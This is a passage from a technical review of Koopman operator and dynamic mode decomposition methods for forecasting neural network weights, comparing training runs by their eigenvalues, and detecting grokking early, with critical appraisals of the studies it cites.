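next w = (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy.

With fixed data, the weight decays geometrically, as in the earlier example. New data at every epoch change the rate of decay and the point the weight decays towards, so no single operator describes the run. Random batches have a similar effect.

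A second difficulty is that weights do not always decay geometrically. On the error surface w⁴/4, for example, the curvature shrinks as w approaches zero. With very small steps, w eventually falls in proportion to 1/√t, which is slower than any geometric decay. An operator fitted early in the run will therefore predict that w approaches zero faster than it does. More generally, when weights move from a steep region to a flat one, their decay rates change, and the minimum they approach may change too.

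The number of snapshots also limits the directions a forecast can include. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) used the last five updates to predict the direction of the next five. Their DMD forecast is a linear combination of those past updates, so it cannot include movement outside their span. If the component of the true movement outside that span has 80% of the movement's length, the cosine similarity between the forecast and the true movement cannot exceed √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, however closely DMD fits the past updates.

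The experiments covered 30 combinations of image classifier and training method, and the language models Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M. One step was an epoch for the classifiers and 1,000 training steps for Pythia. In all 32 comparisons of DMD forecasts, biases and normalization weights were easier to predict than the large weight matrices. The large matrices were mostly unpredictable as a whole, but contained small groups of predictable weights that changed over training.

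On the image classifiers, Wang, Tang and Qi used each forecast to select weights that would keep moving in the same direction. The weights selected by DMD did so more often than those selected by a linear trend. DMD's advantage over making no selection peaked at about 12 percentage points, for matrices where 60% to 70% of all weights kept their direction. The study analysed saved weights and did not test whether the forecasts could speed up training.

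### Weights that move together

Turjeman and colleagues proposed an alternative, correlation mode decomposition, which makes no assumption about the shape of a weight's path:

1. Sample 1,000 weights and calculate how strongly their paths over training correlate.
2. Group the sampled weights by correlation.
3. In each group, choose as the reference the weight that correlates best with the others.
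4. Assign every other weight in the network to the reference it correlates with most.
5. Approximate each weight as wᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ · w_ref(t) + bᵢ, with aᵢ and bᵢ fitted by least squares.

"Mode" here means a group of weights, not a direction attached to an eigenvalue. Twelve groups reproduced the accuracy of the small CIFAR-10 network throughout training, and ResNet18 did best with two. Strong correlation between weights is weak evidence that they influence one another, because any two weights that change linearly during training correlate perfectly, even if neither affects the other.

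The method also cannot forecast on its own, because it needs reference paths that come from training the network. Brokman, Betser and Turjeman (2023), in *Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model*, developed a version that runs alongside training. It raised ResNet18's test accuracy from 90.91% to 92.43%. Two standard ways of averaging the weights over time gave 92.22% and 92.28%, so most of the gain probably comes from smoothing out noise. When Brokman and colleagues periodically replaced the network's weights with the modelled ones and resumed training, accuracy returned to its ordinary course. Gradually setting more of the weights from the references did work, and it roughly halved the number of weights trained over the whole run.

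*Mode Dynamics* (2026) measures how directions in the weight trajectory affect the network's output over time, because a good approximation of the weights does not show which weight changes matter for the network's behaviour.

### Straight-line forecasts of language models

Weight forecasting predates the use of Koopman operators for it. *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2025) traces it to Introspection, a 2017 method that learned from the weight histories of earlier runs. *Less is More* (2025) uses a one-layer network to forecast over many steps. For language models, recent studies mostly extrapolate the weights along straight lines. This is a very restricted Koopman model whose observables are w and the constant 1. Its two eigenvalues always equal 1, so they contain no information about the run.

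In *Leap+Verify*, McEntire (2026) trained GPT-2 124M and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from scratch for 2,000 steps. A forecast passed the strict test if it gave a lower validation loss than the current weights. In Qwen, 37% of straight-line forecasts passed at five steps ahead but only 6% at 100. These rates exclude the 64% of Qwen's checkpoints where the activations were changing fastest. A looser test accepted any forecast whose loss was within 5% of the current loss, so unchanged weights would always pass. Nearly all five-step forecasts passed this test.

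McEntire also reports that forecasts from Adam's running averages failed, with losses at least 100 times too high. But the printed formula omits both the learning rate, 0.00005, and the minus sign that makes the weights move downhill. If the code matches the formula, the forecast moved the weights 20,000 times too far in the wrong direction, so its failure is not evidence against using momentum.

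Forecasts work better in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The typical R², the share of a weight's variation over time that the line explains, was above 0.7 in every reinforcement-learning setting and about 0.4 in supervised fine-tuning. A random walk with no trend has an average R² of about 0.44. The reinforcement-learning figure is well above that, but the fine-tuning figure is no evidence of steady movement.

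One proposed explanation for the straight paths is noise in the reward. Each answer gets a single score, so rare patterns tend to cancel out over many updates, and the most common successful patterns leave a steady drift. Adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised its median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, which supports this explanation.

Forecasting too far ahead lowered accuracy, so Wang, Liu and colleagues alternated between forecasts and real training. With 20 real steps followed by 100 forecast steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 38% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 180 real steps. Standard training took 1,100 steps, 6.1 times as many. For a target of 40%, a schedule of 100 real and 100 forecast steps cut the number of real steps by a factor of 1.6.

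In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduced each weight matrix's training path to its leading singular direction and extrapolated along it in a straight line. Using only the first 15% to 20% of a 500-step run, they matched full training on the MATH benchmark for Qwen models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and came within 1.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. They picked the best of four observation windows by test score at step 500, so these results are slightly optimistic. Replacing the line with a cubic curve reduced the smallest model's accuracy to almost zero by step 300.

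The 8-billion-parameter model also shows how suddenly a forecast can fail. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 73.9% before training to 88.5% after the full run.

| Steps observed | Forecast for step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| 75 | 87.0% | 78.3% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 87.7% | 87.4% | 82.4% |
| 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Observing more training steps doesn't always improve the forecast. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the forecast for step 1,000 was 78.3% accurate after 50 observed steps but only 50.9% after 125. Wei and colleagues conclude that the right observation window has to be found by experiment for each model family.

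Straight-line forecasts have replaced part of the reinforcement learning of models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the largest language model in these DMD tests is Pythia 410M. No published Koopman forecast appears to have replaced part of the pretraining of a model as large as today's leading ones. Storage alone would be an obstacle, because one snapshot of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Storing 10,000 snapshots of that model, the number Dogra and Redman used for their 152-parameter network, would take 160 terabytes.

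## Comparing training runs by their Koopman eigenvalues

Comparing two training runs requires only the eigenvalues of their fitted operators, while forecasting weights requires accurate modes as well as accurate eigenvalues. In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) ask when two runs are the same up to a change of coordinates. They argue that one cannot determine this from loss curves, because losses can differ for reasons unrelated to the dynamics, such as the starting point.

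### Conjugate systems share eigenvalues

Let T₁ and T₂ be the maps that carry the weights of two networks through one training step. The two systems are topologically conjugate if some invertible map h, continuous in both directions, satisfies

h(T₁(x)) = T₂(h(x))

for every x. Training for a step and then translating into the other system's coordinates gives the same result as translating first and then training.

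*Applied Koopmanism* (2012) states that conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues. To see why, let φ be an eigenfunction of the second system with eigenvalue λ, and define ψ(x) = φ(h(x)). Then

ψ(T₁(x)) = φ(h(T₁(x)))
= φ(T₂(h(x)))
= λφ(h(x)) = λψ(x).

So ψ is an eigenfunction of the first system with the same eigenvalue. Because h is invertible, the argument also works in the other direction. If h only maps a larger system onto a smaller one, the two are semi-conjugate, and the smaller system's eigenvalues are a subset of the larger one's.

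Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function a network computes. Two runs that differ only in neuron order can therefore follow very different paths in weight space. Their true and fitted eigenvalues still agree, because reordering, like whitening, only changes the coordinates of the fit. Reordering also preserves lengths and angles, so unlike whitening, it leaves the fitted eigenvalues unchanged even when the fit is truncated or has fewer snapshots than weights.

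### From equal eigenvalues back to conjugacy

Redman and colleagues also rely on the converse, that systems with equal eigenvalues are conjugate. This needs several conditions.

One concerns smoothness. In the bowl-shaped error surface used earlier, a learning rate of 0.1 gives the eigenvalue 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.05 gives 0.95. The two systems are still topologically conjugate, through the map h that keeps the sign of w and raises its size to the power 0.487, since 0.9^0.487 = 0.95. *Topological, smooth and holomorphic classifications of nonautonomous linear differential systems* (2011) gives general formulas for such maps. The derivation above still holds, because if any continuous function counts as an observable, both systems have every number between 0 and 1 as an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues distinguish the systems only if the observables and h must be smooth, which excludes this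 h because its slope is infinite at the minimum. Under that restriction, two runs that follow the same path at different speeds count as different.

Two systems can also have equivalent Koopman operators when no change of coordinates turns one into the other. Mezić (2017), in *Koopman Operator Spectrum and Data Analysis*, recalls that von Neumann and Kolmogorov showed this with counterexamples. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, work through one that uses infinite sequences of symbols, shifted by one place at each step. The Koopman operator for sequences of two symbols is equivalent to the one for sequences of three. But a change of coordinates would preserve the number of sequences that return to themselves after n steps, which is 2ⁿ for two symbols and 3ⁿ for three.

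Near a stable fixed point, the converse can hold. Under suitable smoothness conditions, an n-dimensional system has n principal eigenvalues, whose products give the rest, and their eigenfunctions can serve as coordinates. Two systems with the same principal eigenvalues become the same linear system in these coordinates, so a change of coordinates maps one to the other. But this argument needs all n eigenvalues, and a typical fit returns ten for a network with thousands of weights. If one system decays at rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and another at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, a fit that captures only the two slowest patterns gives the same eigenvalues for both. Two fits can also share an eigenvalue of 1 because both runs converge to a nonzero limit.

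Equivalent systems can also produce different fitted eigenvalues. *Algorithmic (Semi-)Conjugacy via Koopman Operator Theory* (Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues, 2022) compared two optimization algorithms that are conjugate by construction. On the function x², their eigenvalues agreed to within 10⁻¹⁵ from every starting point. On −cos x, which has many minima, the eigenvalues differed when the two algorithms started in regions with different long-run behaviour.

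The choice of observables can also make conjugate systems look different. Godara and colleagues took a system that shrinks towards a fixed point and rewrote it in wavy coordinates. Dynamical Similarity Analysis, which compares two fitted Koopman matrices after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible, gave a distance of up to 0.8 between the original and the rewritten version. Searching over changes of the system's coordinates gave at most 0.08, although the search was limited to a family known to contain the right one. Comparing eigenvalues requires no rotation, but the result still depends on which observables each fit retains.

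### From weights to a distance

For networks, Redman and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network from random initial weights. Train nine more from the same weights with random changes of about 0.1%, using the same order of batches.
2. Record the weights between the last hidden layer and the output at every step, and stack successive values into delay coordinates.
3. Fit a version of DMD to the ten trajectories together and keep ten modes.
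4. Pair the eigenvalues of two such fits so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. This total is essentially the Wasserstein distance.
5. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether the partners swap sets, and recompute the distance. Repeat this 100 times and report how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the true one.

The small perturbations in step 1 produce several trajectories that probably lead to the same minimum. The networks trained from perturbed weights ended with nearly the same test loss as the original. Using only the last layer keeps the fit small, but that layer is not a complete state because its next update also depends on the earlier layers.

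The control in step 5 does not test whether a difference exceeds random error. Swapping partners between runs leaves the distance within each pair unchanged, so the old pairing still gives the old total and the best pairing cannot give a larger one. The reported percentage therefore counts only ties, the shuffles in which the old pairing is still the best. Ties are common when partners are much closer to each other than to other pairs. For example, the eigenvalues 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would tie with 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85 in every shuffle, although a pattern with eigenvalue 0.85 is almost twice as large after ten steps as one with eigenvalue 0.8. Two tight clusters of ten eigenvalues, one from each run, would tie in only about 0.2% of shuffles, even if the clusters were 0.01 apart.

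| Comparison | Shuffles at least as distant | Conclusion of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent and gradient descent | 25% | Equivalent |
| Either of these and bisection | 0% | Different |
| 10 and 40 hidden units | 81% | Similar |
| 5 and 40 hidden units | 55% | Different |
| LeNet and ResNet-20, first four windows | 2%, 2%, 0%, 4% | Different |

### Two optimizers with a known equivalence

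The first row tests whether the eigenvalues reveal a known equivalence between two optimizers. Online mirror descent takes its gradient steps in transformed coordinates. With the transformation used here, it matches ordinary gradient descent on u, where x = exp(u), exactly in continuous time and approximately for small steps. Redman and colleagues minimized tan(x₁) + tan(x₂) with both methods, running each for 100 steps from 25 starting points. The equivalence was not obvious from the trajectories or loss curves, but the two sets of eigenvalues nearly coincided. All were real and positive, whereas the bisection method, which repeatedly halves an interval, had complex eigenvalues.

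This is good evidence that the procedure can detect an equivalence that loss curves don't show. But bisection is easy to distinguish from the other two methods. Ordinary gradient descent on x would have been a harder test, because it resembles them without sharing their change of coordinates.

The runs also stopped far from the minimum. In this version of mirror descent, each step increases 1/x by the learning rate, 0.01, times the slope of the function. A variable that starts at 0.1 therefore only falls to about 0.09 after 100 steps, while the minimum is at 0.01. The fitted eigenvalues describe this early movement, but the theorem is about eigenvalues determined by behaviour near the fixed point.

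### Networks of different width

Next, Redman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units on MNIST for one epoch, using 25 independent networks per width. The eigenvalues at width 10 were closer to those at width 40 than the eigenvalues at width 5 were. The researchers conclude that going from 5 to 40 units changes the training dynamics, whereas going from 10 to 40 mainly adds capacity. The loss curves show only that wider networks reach lower loss.

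Strictly speaking, none of these networks can be conjugate, whatever their eigenvalues, because no continuous map with a continuous inverse exists between spaces of different dimensions. The smallest network has about 4,000 weights and the largest about 32,000. At most, the test can show that the dominant patterns change at similar rates.

The evidence that width 5 differs is mixed. The difference was significant in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the distances, but not in the shuffle control. The control's result for narrow and wide networks was 55%, which makes them look more alike than the two optimizers known to be equivalent.

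Networks that differ only in their random seed give a better baseline. Dhor and Chen also needed such a baseline, because their layer spectra differed even between copies of the same model. Among the 25 networks of width 40, typical distances were similar to those between widths 10 and 40, so the comparison provides no evidence of a difference between these two widths. The distance for width 5 is larger than a change of seed usually produces.

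But the number of delays also changed with width, from 64 for width 5 to 32 for width 10 and 8 for width 40, which kept the stacked vectors similar in length. Aswani and colleagues had seen eigenvalues move towards the unit circle as they stacked more states, so some of the difference attributed to width could come from the delays. Fitting every width with the same number of delays would show how much.

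### LeNet and ResNet-20

Redman and colleagues compared LeNet, a small convolutional network, with ResNet-20, a deeper one with skip connections. They divided the first epoch of training into windows of 100 steps and fitted each window separately. In both networks, the eigenvalues were most distinctive in the first window and settled after about 700 steps. Earlier researchers had found a similar timeline using simple measures such as training loss and gradient size. The eigenvalues also showed that ResNet-20 changed more than LeNet between steps 100 and 700, and that the two networks differed in each of the first four windows.

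Redman and colleagues infer that training dynamics are specific to the architecture, but they trained LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, so the difference in dynamics could come from the images. Training both networks on the same images would separate the two explanations.

### Transformers that grok

Some networks show grokking: they fit their training data early but perform poorly on new examples for a long time, then suddenly generalize. This often occurs when small transformers learn modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Holding the norm of the weights constant can prevent grokking, so that training and test accuracy rise at about the same time.

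Redman and colleagues compared the first 100 training steps of constrained and unconstrained one-layer transformers, long before grokking, using 20 seeds for each. The last layer has more than 65,000 weights, so they reduced these to ten principal components before adding 32 delays. Both kinds of network had a pair of complex eigenvalues, which lay on the unit circle in the constrained networks and outside it in the unconstrained ones. They report no shuffle percentage for this comparison.

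The eigenvalues differed between the two groups over these 100 steps, even though the test loss was almost the same. The training loss also differed, but when Redman and colleagues trained the constrained networks for 200 steps, which brought their training loss closer to that of the others, the eigenvalues remained distinct.

The result shows that the two kinds of run differ from the start, but it doesn't identify the cause of grokking. The constraint changes the update rule and stops the full weight vector from growing. An eigenvalue outside the unit circle represents growth, so its absence from the constrained runs may be a direct effect of the constraint. The weight norm would distinguish the two kinds of run without a Koopman model.

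Redman and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to identify grokking before it happens, but they did not test a forecast. A test would require predicting which runs with the same update rule will grok and which will not.

### Later tests of early warning

Redman's *Shedding Light on the Blackbox* (2025) describes the method as the first rigorous comparison of training dynamics. A review, *Koopman operator theory* (2026), suggests that the Koopman spectrum is "a natural invariant" for characterizing these dynamics. However, the most direct later test on grokking uses the linear model's fitting error rather than its eigenvalues.

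In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained two-layer transformers on modular addition. At each step they recorded the log-probability of the right answer for 100 fixed training examples and summarized them with 19 quantiles. They fitted DMD with delays to short windows of training and measured the error in the DMD model's reconstruction of each window. Their method raised an alarm when this error exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two successive windows.

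On 17 runs with new seeds, the error ranked grokking runs above the others with an AUROC of about 0.93. The alarm went off in four of the five runs that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps beforehand, but also in six of the 12 that did not. On another set of seeds, the same rule caught none of the grokking runs. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also varied between runs and affected when they generalized, so the ranking may partly reflect differences in weight decay.

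Simpler measures were better at identifying which runs grok. On a shared set of 22 runs, the total weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.41 for the largest DMD error in each run. (The 0.93 figure comes from a different scoring rule.) The DMD error was more useful for timing. With thresholds set to give the same rate of false alarms, the DMD error flagged 75% of the grokking runs, while the norm gave no alarms.

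Wang and colleagues also compared the linear model with a prediction of no change. At the weight decay where grokking was typical, the linear model's relative error on held-out steps was 0.276, compared with 0.378 for the no-change prediction. The same small random change to the network had about three times as much effect in windows with a high DMD error as in windows with a low one. But halving the learning rate whenever the error rose did not reliably speed up grokking, and one run in ten failed.

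They advise against interpreting the eigenvalues when the error is high, because the linear model then describes the window poorly. This limits how well the eigenvalues can explain grokking, since the error tends to be high around the transition.

A measure that doesn't use a Koopman model also tracks the transition. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) follows the gap between the second and third singular values of a window of recent weight updates, ignoring their order. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 grokking runs, but in none of the 12 runs on the same tasks without weight decay. It also shrank in only one of six runs with the same weight decay on tasks where the networks did not grok, a control missing from the eigenvalue comparison. But these results use values from after grokking, so they identify a transition that has already happened.
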